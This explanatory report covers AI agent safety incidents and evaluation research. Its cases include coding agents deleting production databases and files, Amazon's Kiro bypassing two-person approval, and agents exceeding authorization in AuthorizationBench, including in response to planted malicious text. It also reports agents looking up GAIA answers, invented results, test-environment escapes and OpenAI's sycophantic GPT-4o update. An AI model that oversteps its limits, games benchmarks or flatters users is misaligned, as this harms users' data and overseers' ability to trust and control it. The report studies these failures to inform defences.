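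Crane complained that every Railway token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and he conceded that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production database. But the three kinds of token Abdelwahab describes differ in where they apply. He mentions limits on particular actions only for a separate login system for outside apps, so a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete its data. Crane's proposal to limit tokens by operation would prevent this.

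Agents can also gain too much power by acting under a person's identity. Wang and colleagues describe how Kiro, an agent that Amazon had assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A company can give an agent fewer rights than the engineer it is helping if the agent has its own account.

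PocketOS separated its test and live environments, but one token gave access to both. Separation protects data only if the test environment has its own credentials and storage, so that a mistaken command there cannot reach live data. In another case in the AI Incident Database, software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that he had asked GPT-5.6 Sol for sample data for local testing. The agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup command that emptied a table in his production database.

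On a personal computer, a developer can run the agent in a container or virtual machine, an isolated environment that holds only the files the task needs. If the Claude Code developer had put copies there, with no links to the originals, the agent could have deleted only the copies. Partial protections are easy to overestimate. In *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's support forum about an agent that deleted a user's documents, staff explained that the protection for files outside a project did not cover terminal commands. They also said that Cursor had no Windows equivalent of its Mac sandbox, so a command could delete anything the user could.

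### Checking a deletion and undoing it

A dry run lists what a command would do without doing it. In the Claude Code case, it would have listed about 55,550 files, more than seven times as many as the developer wanted to delete. A script can do this check itself by finding each file's real location and stopping if any file is outside the test folder. However, the dry run has to treat links exactly as the real deletion does. If it had counted each junction as a single item, the list would have looked harmless.

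At PocketOS, a count of the items to be deleted would not have helped, because the agent deleted only one volume. Crane wanted a warning that named the service using the volume. Railway's website already let users review a list of changes before applying them, but the agent bypassed the website.

Delayed deletion can undo even mistakes that nobody anticipated. The system hides deleted data but erases it only after a set time, and until then anyone with the right access can restore it. This works only if the agent cannot shorten the delay and someone notices the loss in time. Crane noticed within ten minutes. But with Railway's new 48-hour delay, data that an agent deletes on a Friday afternoon is erased on Sunday afternoon, before some businesses reopen.

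After a deletion, recovery depends on backups, which should be in separate storage under credentials that the agent does not have. PocketOS's ordinary backups were inside the same volume as its live data, and Claude Code destroyed a project's Git history along with the live files. A remote copy of a Git project would have survived, but it contains only what the developer told Git to record. In *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning*, Cursor staff told another user that downloading the project again would not restore files that Git had been ignoring.

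If a company backs up its data every T days and a deletion happens at a random time, it loses T/2 days of work on average. Daily backups would limit the average loss to half a day, whereas Crane's last accessible copy was three months old. Companies also need to practise restoring their backups. Railway had usable copies all along but could not tell its customer this for more than 30 hours.

### Confirmation prompts

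Delays and backups don't help with actions such as the email that made the students regret delegating, so a safeguard has to work before the action happens. A confirmation prompt holds an action until the user approves it. Crane wants a step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. Prisma, which makes database software, has its tool refuse the most destructive commands from agents it detects until a person consents.

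A check on dangerous actions works only if the software recognizes them. An agent can write a program that deletes files and then run it, in which case the software checks only the command that starts the program. Cursor staff described this as a known limitation of their delete checks.

People also tire of approving commands. Adversa AI, a security company with an interest in the problem, reports that coding agents can generate dozens of commands per minute and that many users have switched off the approval prompts. Vendors offer settings for this, such as "YOLO mode" in Cursor and "Brave mode" in JetBrains' coding tools. In *Disallow dangerous command in AI plugin*, JetBrains support staff said that their agents ask by default before running terminal commands, but that Brave mode turns this off.

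People might need fewer prompts if they could set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 scripted actions: 11 were necessary for its tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

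One group approved or denied every action. In another, a language model let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining participants first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time, including writing rules | Approved deleting an old timesheet when asked |
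|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s | 35% |
| Model first, then user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s | 36% |
| User's own rules, then user | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s | 59% |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, participants who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model's group, but this difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

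Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions themselves. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, 199 triggered a request for approval, and participants approved 133 of those. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked the remaining 31.

People who objected most strongly may have chosen "never", leaving more lenient participants to answer the prompts. This could raise the approval rate, but it does not explain the weaker protection, because the 39.6% figure includes everything that "never" blocked. Writing rules may have made people feel safer and so less careful, although Yan did not test this. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group alone after random assignment had begun.

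The experiment shows little sign of approval fatigue, since the people who saw the most prompts also blocked the most overreach. But the session took about eleven minutes and put none of their own data or money at risk, so it is weak evidence about developers who answer prompts all day for months.

Prompts were far from reliable even in such a short session, since the group that decided on every action still approved 40% of the overreach. Some of these approvals were reasonable, because Yan defined overreach by the assigned task and not by what participants wanted. For example, 88% of this group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But more than a third approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which is harder to defend.

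"Never" rules stopped every overreach action they covered, but they would have stopped necessary actions too. The agent had to spend, send and delete some things to do its job, and participants chose "never" for only six of the 105 rules in those categories. For private data, which none of the tasks required, 10 of 35 participants chose "never". This suggests that people need narrower rules, such as a ban on deletions outside one folder. Scoped credentials can enforce such rules, so that prompts are needed only for the few irreversible actions that still require a decision.

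Plain-language rules are also technically difficult to enforce. Yan built a system that used a language model to sort tools by their consequences, and tested it with simulated "never" rules. The system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and 11% still got through when it referred uncertain cases to the user. Yan concluded that it was not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

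### How common such incidents are

Adversa AI found nine public cases between June 2025 and July 2026 in which a coding agent destroyed data. A broader collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 622 of them as destructive actions. Across all the reports, it rated 121 as severe and 1,468 as having done no real damage. Nobody has verified the reports.

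The Loss of Control Observatory, a government-backed UK project, recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 with evidence of scheming or related behaviour, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). Over 300 were recorded in July, almost twice as many as in June. The project relies on posts on X, mostly by software developers, so it misses incidents that people do not notice or report, and the rise in July could partly reflect wider use or greater attention.

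*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI evaluation research organization METR, is more selective. It collects 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* reported that these include escapes from test environments and invented results. Of the 44, 25 involved both overreach and deception. METR (2026) scores overreach by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, so an accidental deletion such as the one in the Claude Code case would probably score low, however much data it destroyed.

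OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of problematic episodes, according to an Axios report based on unnamed sources and relayed in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. Most of the episodes have caused no known harm, and many occurred in internal tests.

These totals differ mainly because their compilers counted different things. None of them gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident. A benchmark such as AuthorizationBench can measure a failure rate because its testers know how many attempts the agent made. The counts of live-data incidents show only that destructive errors recur across several vendors' products.

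### The dispute over blame

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway for the loss of his data, but many people online blamed him, as Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"). The Daily WTF, a site about programming failures, criticized both Railway's all-powerful tokens and PocketOS's decision to keep one in its code. TechRadar reports that the Claude Code developer's post attracted more than 1,400 responses and that the prevailing view was that he should have kept a remote backup.

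The users' critics have a fair point, because a separate backup is cheap and protects against every kind of deletion, including a person's own mistake. In another support thread, *Your AI assistant completely deleted all my files from my computer*, Cursor staff also called backups "a must" and refused compensation because the command had come from the user's session, not from a Cursor bug. They also mentioned a list for blocking dangerous commands, but another participant could not find it in the documentation staff had linked, and staff apologized for the confusion. It is hard to blame users for not turning on a protection that the vendor's own staff cannot describe clearly.

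User carelessness does not explain every case. Adversa AI estimates that switched-off safeguards account for about half of its nine cases, and some of the others happened with the permission system on. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that these are failures of tools, not agents, and that people should be able to delegate database work safely. He writes for Prisma, which sells such a tool, but Railway's response partly supports him. Abdelwahab at first defended the system by saying it had handled a valid request as it always did. This is close to the "performed as designed" defence that Woods and Sarter rejected in aviation. Yet Railway changed the design within days, and the new delay protects all its customers, whether or not they know about the PocketOS incident.

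Crane's case against Railway is strongest on the token, because Railway concedes that its setup process steered customers towards more access than they needed. It is weaker on the backups. Crane himself quotes the warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and a copy with another provider would have spared him most of that weekend's work.

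## Measuring the reliability of AI agents before deployment

A company has to test a new agent before deployment to learn how often it will fail on the company's tasks. Past incidents, such as the deletions described above, are not enough to estimate this. Most published tests report an average success rate, the share of benchmark tasks that the agent completed, often in a single run. This average leaves out much of what the company needs to know, including whether the agent would succeed at the same task again and how much damage its failures would do.

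### What a success rate hides

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks four times, and each succeeds in 20 of its 40 runs, a success rate of 50%. One agent is steady: it always solves the same five tasks and never solves the others. The other is erratic and solves each task in two of its four attempts. Only the steady agent's failures are predictable, and agents A and B in the first section's billing office differ in the same way.

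Rabanser and colleagues, a research group at Princeton University, express this difference in a metric named outcome consistency. For each task, let p be the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. The variance of the pass/fail results is p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score for the task:

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

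An agent's outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. The steady agent has p = 1 on five tasks and p = 0 on the other five. The formula gives 1 for both values, so the agent's consistency is 1. The erratic agent has p = 0.5 on every task, so its consistency is 0. An agent that failed every run would also score 1, so the metric is of little use without the success rate.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website of the group's results, describes a mistake in the first version of the metric. That version estimated the variance in a way that gave a task a score of zero whenever its runs disagreed, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five looked as erratic as a coin toss. Four outside readers independently pointed this out. Under the corrected formula, four successes in five runs give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Luck still affects the score when there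 are so few runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would average about 0.2 over five runs, because on some tasks four or five of the runs would agree by chance.

A deployed agent often has to succeed every time. The measure pass^k, which appeared in the 2024 paper on the benchmark τ-bench, is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k runs. If it succeeds with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, that chance is p^k. For an agent with a 90% success rate and eight runs,

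0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

so it would complete a task eight times in a row only 43% of the time. This calculation assumes that the agent has the same 90% chance on every task. If it always solved nine tasks in ten and never solved the tenth, pass^8 would be 90%. An average of 90% is compatible with anything between these two figures, and only repeated runs can show where a particular agent falls.

Developers also use a similarly named measure, pass@k, which is the chance of at least one success in k runs. It favours erratic agents, even though an airline customer who asks for a refund gets only one attempt. In the example above, the erratic agent solved all ten tasks at least once in four runs, while the steady agent solved only five. But the steady agent solved its five tasks in all four runs, which the erratic agent did not manage on any task.

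METR's time horizons give another hint of unreliability. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time and the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. A wide gap between the two means that the model starts to fail on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon. If a model's 50% horizon were ten hours and its 80% horizon two hours, a company that needs an 80% success rate should plan for two-hour tasks. However, the gap does not show how consistent a model is, because it would be the same for a model that always fails on a particular fifth of two-hour tasks and for one that fails on each of them a fifth of the time.

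### Four parts of reliability

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet apply this definition to AI agents. Users may ask an agent for almost anything, so testers have no fixed set of requests from which to calculate a failure rate. Failure is also hard to define when an agent reaches the right result by an unsafe route. Rabanser and colleagues instead looked for concerns that recur in the safety standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They chose consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which they measure with twelve metrics.

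Consistency can also be measured in an agent's actions and resource use. One metric compares how often the agent takes each type of action in different runs, and another compares the order of its actions. A third divides the standard deviation of each resource, such as money or time, by its mean and averages these ratios. If the average ratio is r, the score is e^(−r), so a ratio of 0.5 gives a score of about 0.61. A company would find it hard to budget for an agent with that score, even if the agent always succeeded.

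Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under normal ones:

R = min(accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, 1)

After the billing office changed its date format, agent A would score 0.50 and agent B 0.98. The ratio does not show changes that cancel out. An agent that fails ten tasks it solved before the change, but solves ten others for the first time, still scores 1, although anyone who depended on the first ten would notice.

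Predictability concerns whether people can tell from an agent's stated confidence when it is likely to fail. The researchers ask the agent, after each task, to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether these ratings match the success rate overall. As Princeton's *Methodology* describes, the researchers sort the tasks into ten bins by confidence. If bin b holds n_b of the N tasks, then

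calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × |success rate in b − average confidence in b|

Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right. The score is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident in the success, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. If an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks and rates its confidence at 70% every time, its calibration is a perfect 1, but its discrimination is 0.5 because its ratings don't show which 30 tasks failed. Another agent with the same success rate might report 95% confidence on the tasks it completes and 30% on those it fails. Its calibration is only 0.875, but its discrimination is 1. A company using the second agent could catch every failure by having a clerk check the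 results rated below 50%.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore use the Brier score, which rewards both properties, as their overall measure of predictability. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The two agents in the example score 0.79 and 0.97. The agent rates its confidence only after it has finished, so even with an excellent score, the rating comes too late to stop it from sending an email or deleting a database.

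Safety has two components here. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, such as a ban on cancelling a booking without the customer's consent. The other component is harm severity. A language model acting as judge rates the worst violation in each task as low, medium or high, and these ratings carry weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Then

harm severity score = 1 − average weight over the tasks with a violation

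and the safety score is

1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score)

which is 1 minus the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because averaging would hide rare disasters, such as when an agent behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. They treat safety as a hard constraint that other strengths cannot offset. But their safety score is itself an average, so this agent would score 0.99 on it. Each violation's weight is capped at 1, so wiping a production database lowers the score no more than four minor violations in four separate tasks would. Anyone using the score should also read the individual violations.

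### Results for 15 models

The Princeton group tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require steps such as browsing the web, reading files or writing code, and people answer over 90% of them correctly. In τ-bench, a simulated customer asks the agent to change a flight booking or pay a refund, and the agent must follow the airline's rules. Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26.

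Each agent was to attempt every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the random sampling that normally varies its answers. The remaining variation came from other sources, such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the load on shared servers. Companies that leave random sampling on may see less consistent behaviour than the researchers did.

Before publishing their final results, the researchers found that agents could look up the answers to the GAIA benchmark. The correct answer was in a file the agent could open, and some agents went straight to websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. The researchers blocked these routes and reran the tests. An agent that looks up the answers will seem accurate and consistent, so a company that tests agents on its own tasks should also read some of the transcripts.

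Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

The contrast between accuracy and reliability is partly an effect of the reliability scale, on which agents can score well by being consistent and robust while failing most tasks. The lowest-ranked agent on the tracker had an accuracy of only 16.7% but a reliability score of 0.69. The top-ranked agent had an accuracy of 74.6% and a reliability score of 0.87. Its failure rate was 70% lower, and its shortfall from a perfect reliability score was 58% smaller. By this comparison, reliability lags behind accuracy, but by less than it appears from the raw scores.

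The average also combines parts that improved at very different rates. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* illustrate this with results on the 26 airline tasks. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
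| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Compliance | 0.949 | 0.936 |

Outcome consistency hardly changed, although accuracy rose by 19 points. The figures match three runs of each task (78 in all) rather than the five that the paper describes, because 62 successes in 78 runs is 79.5%, and no number of successes in 130 runs rounds to that percentage. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.2 gave mixed results on six of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on five. The number of runs with a rule violation rose from four to five. A difference of one task or one run is too small to mean anything, so these pages show no real change in consistency or rule violations.

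GPT-5.5 solved many more tasks than GPT-5.2 but was about as likely to get different results on the same task. Its higher accuracy should have raised its consistency by itself. An agent that succeeds 79.5% of the time cannot score below about 0.35 for consistency, even if its failures are random, while an agent that succeeds 60.3% of the time could score as low as 0.04. GPT-5.5 was less consistent on GAIA than on τ-bench, scoring 0.61 and 0.84 respectively across all the consistency metrics, according to *Agent*, Princeton's page about the model.

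Across all 15 models, smaller ones were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs. Agents also tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order.

Calibration improved clearly in recent models, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench. On GAIA, discrimination stagnated, and in some of the newest models it got worse. The most accurate agent on the tracker averaged 80.0% across both benchmarks but had a discrimination score of 0.54. A company could trust such an agent's estimate of how often it fails, but the agent's confidence scores would barely help the company decide which results to check.

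Some of the progress in predictability comes from higher accuracy. If each agent had reported its average success rate as its confidence every time, GPT-5.2 would have had a Brier score of 0.761 and GPT-5.5 a score of 0.837. Their actual scores were 0.695 and 0.844, so GPT-5.2's confidence ratings were worse than a constant guess and GPT-5.5's were barely better. The likely reason is overconfidence, which the researchers found in every agent on τ-bench.

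Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed, but the test was quite mild. The test software triggered a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, in 20% of the agent's calls to its tools. In the paper's pseudocode, however, the software then retries up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so an agent would see a fault in only about 2% of its calls. Nine in ten faults are also explicit errors, so truncated, malformed or empty data, which an agent might mistake for a real answer, would reach it in about one call in 500. The test shows that agents cope with occasional, obvious failures, but it provides little evidence of how they handle tools that often return bad data.

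Agents differed more when the researchers reworded the instructions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five versions of each task in the style of real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and incomplete sentences. Several models that handled technical faults well lost accuracy on these versions, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think the benchmarks differed because an airline request allows only a few sensible actions, whereas an agent that misreads an open question may search for the wrong thing and build on the mistake.

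Some rewordings also changed the difficulty. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a supposedly equivalent version names France and Paris, which the agent would otherwise have to identify itself. Such hints would make agents look more robust than they are. A company can avoid this by using several real requests for the same thing from its own records.

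Recent models broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in every model. A company that plans to let an agent handle payments could therefore have ordinary software calculate the amounts.

### How far the results carry

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the two benchmarks they used cover only a small part of what people ask agents to do. One has just 26 tasks, so a single task can move a score by nearly 0.04. They also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it step by step. They accept that other scaffolds could produce very different results, and they plan to test commercial ones such as Claude Code. For now, the scores describe a model in one particular setup, and a company that uses another should repeat the tests.

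The safety results also depend on GPT-4o, which read each transcript and assessed whether the agent had broken a rule and how badly. Rabanser and colleagues list this as a weakness and want to add human checks. The broad decline in violations is probably real, because the weakest agent on the tracker complied in 67% of cases and the strongest in 99%. Differences of one or two percentage points between leading models could come from errors in GPT-4o's assessments.

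A more fundamental objection is that the metrics are redundant, because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can truthfully rate its confidence at 100%. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Harder benchmarks will probably keep agents from reaching it for some time. Until then, two agents with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how they fail, as the steady and erratic agents do.

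The reply is convincing for robustness and safety, because an agent can score perfectly on the original tasks and still lack either. It is weaker for outcome consistency, because the lowest possible consistency score rises with accuracy, from 0 at 50% accuracy to 0.64 at 90% and 0.92 at 98%. Comparing the consistency of agents with very different accuracy can therefore be misleading. The results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 still support the researchers, since consistency barely rose when accuracy did.

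Some users do not want consistency. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless. Rabanser and colleagues respond that deployers can drop or reweight any metric that does not suit their purpose. This is sensible, but it makes the overall score less useful for comparing products, since a vendor could choose weights that favour its own. They also warn that developers may optimize for the metrics without fixing the underlying faults.

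The group also claims that its tests could have revealed the weaknesses behind several known failures, including the database deletion by Replit's agent. It did not run the tests on those systems, so this is a judgement in hindsight. A safety test can reveal an agent's tendency to delete a database only if it includes a database the agent can delete and circumstances that lead the agent to do so.

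Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real work. They give no figures, because the right minimum depends on who checks the results. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to a programmer who reviews its code, but it would be unacceptable if it paid refunds by itself.

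### Whether agents stay within their authorization

An agent can be accurate and consistent and still do things its user did not permit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, used a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, to measure how often this happens. They started from 44 cases of agents going beyond their instructions, documented in news reports, online forums, research papers and other public sources.

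Each case has an authorization contract that lists the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions the user did not authorize. In one case, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent completes the task if it reports the right fix, and exceeds its authorization if it posts on the forum from the user's account. A judge assesses completion and authorization separately, so an agent can complete the task and still be marked as exceeding its authorization. In this example, the agent did both, and the post it published contained sensitive code.

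Language models turned the contracts into working tasks with simulated email accounts, files and other services. The researchers then produced variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, which gave 286 tasks. Every task has an authorized way to finish, but nothing prevents the agent from taking the unauthorized action. The agent can also ask a user simulated by another model, which replies only when asked and refuses anything outside the contract. Two people reviewed a sample of 35 tasks, and one judged 94% of them to be well designed while the other judged all of them to be.

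Zhang and colleagues tested four models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran each model on every task with low and high reasoning effort and in three scaffolds, for a total of 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether the agent had overstepped. A person who labelled 100 of the runs without seeing its verdicts agreed with it on 97.

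Agents took unauthorized actions in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both with high reasoning effort in OpenAI's scaffold. Zhang and colleagues built every task from a known failure or a variant of one, and each task contains something that tempts or misleads the agent. In 118 of the 286 tasks, this is malicious text planted by a third party. The rate in ordinary use is therefore probably much lower, though nobody has measured it, and the results don't support the paper's claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. The benchmark could also miss violations, because the judge checks only for the unauthorized actions in the contract.

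Task success did not indicate whether an agent had stayed within its authorization. Agents completed 92% of the tasks and overstepped their authorization in 19.1% of those completed runs, almost exactly the rate across all runs. Agents could also overstep in runs they failed to complete. When a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a quarterly target in its workspace, it searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file before running out of steps.

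More reasoning barely changed the average rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Both changes were statistically significant, so a company cannot assume that a higher setting is safer and has to test the model it intends to use. It should also test its own scaffold, because GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's scaffold and 18.9% in Anthropic's. This difference supports the objection that the Princeton group tested each benchmark with only one scaffold.

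Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of similar tasks and found that agents overstepped more often when they faced an everyday difficulty (23.5% of runs) than when they encountered a planted malicious text (17.6%). The difficulties included approved procedures that took longer than unauthorized shortcuts. Developers have probably put more work into making agents resist planted instructions. A company that tests agents only against attacks would miss many cases in which an honest user's agent oversteps.

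Tests that check only for harm can also miss unauthorized actions. Over a third of the out-of-authorization runs came from tasks in which the unauthorized action did no direct damage to anyone's safety or privacy. Users may still object to such actions, as the students in the OpenClaw experiment did when the agent sent an email without showing it to them first.

Agents overstepped their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after adjustment for model, scaffold, reasoning effort and type of task. This is only an association, because the researchers did not randomly assign which agents would ask. Agents may ask more often when the limits of their authority are easy to see, and such limits are also easier to respect.

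In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both asked a question and overstepped, it asked only after its first unauthorized action. Asking in time may therefore help more than the two percentages suggest. But it may help less with real users, because the simulated user always refused unauthorized requests, and Yan's experiment with approval prompts showed that real people are less strict.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated 30 of the tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations of model, effort and scaffold. Agents completed the task without overstepping in 75.7% of single runs, and in all three runs for 63.6% of cases, where a case is one task paired with one combination. If every case had the same chance of success, the second figure would be 0.757³, or about 43%. Agents overstepped at least once in 24.3% of cases. If oversteps were spread at random at the overall rate of 19.2%, that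 figure would be about 47%. Agents therefore tend to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks. A company that tests an agent on its own tasks has a good chance of finding these oversteps before deployment and can then block the specific actions.

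## Two OpenAI releases: one withdrawn after launch, one stopped before it

Companies that buy an agent can test it on their own tasks, but the developer of a general chatbot doesn't know what hundreds of millions of people will ask. OpenAI therefore has to judge from samples whether a new model is ready. In April 2025 it launched an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. In September 2026 it shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before launch because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

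### An update that flattered its users

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model's tendency to pursue human approval, often through flattery or agreement, instead of improving its answers. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, after the April update, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week.

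OpenAI traced the problem to reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. In this stage, the model answers prompts, software scores the answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This could change which answers training favours. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone would favour the frank answer. If user approval makes up 30% of the total, the frank answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69, so training favours the flattering one.

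OpenAI had also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and trained it on fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs data is a likely but unproven cause.

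### Why the checks missed it

Before launch, the update passed OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying emotional reliance.

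The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the training. A model trained to win approval will probably also get good ratings in a trial. OpenAI could have learned more from a measure not used in training, such as whether the model still disagreed with users who were plainly wrong.

OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that this model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their vague unease against good test results and launched the model because users in the trial had liked it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

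The decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have at the time. OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they were uneasy about most updates, their doubts carried little information. But the company could have asked the testers for examples of what felt wrong and turned those examples into a test, with little downside beyond a delay.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability and hallucination (invented facts) as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised an "alpha" phase for users who want to test a model early, and public notes on the known limitations of even minor updates. The programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" but compared the second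 to a good engineering report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

### Staged rollout and rollback

After the launch, OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals for two days. By Sunday 27 April it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

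In a staged rollout, developers release a new version to a small share of users and expand only if the results are good. This limits how many people encounter a fault before anyone notices it, but only if the developers' measurements can detect the fault. OpenAI used a staged rollout, but expanded it because the A/B test couldn't distinguish a model that users liked from one that served them well.

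The rollback restored the old model, but it could not undo any decisions people had already made on the new model's advice. Similarly, rolling back an agent does not recall messages it has already sent.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes contained too little information. People who had learned over months how far to trust ChatGPT were suddenly using a different model under the same name. Their trust may have become badly calibrated within days, without any warning.

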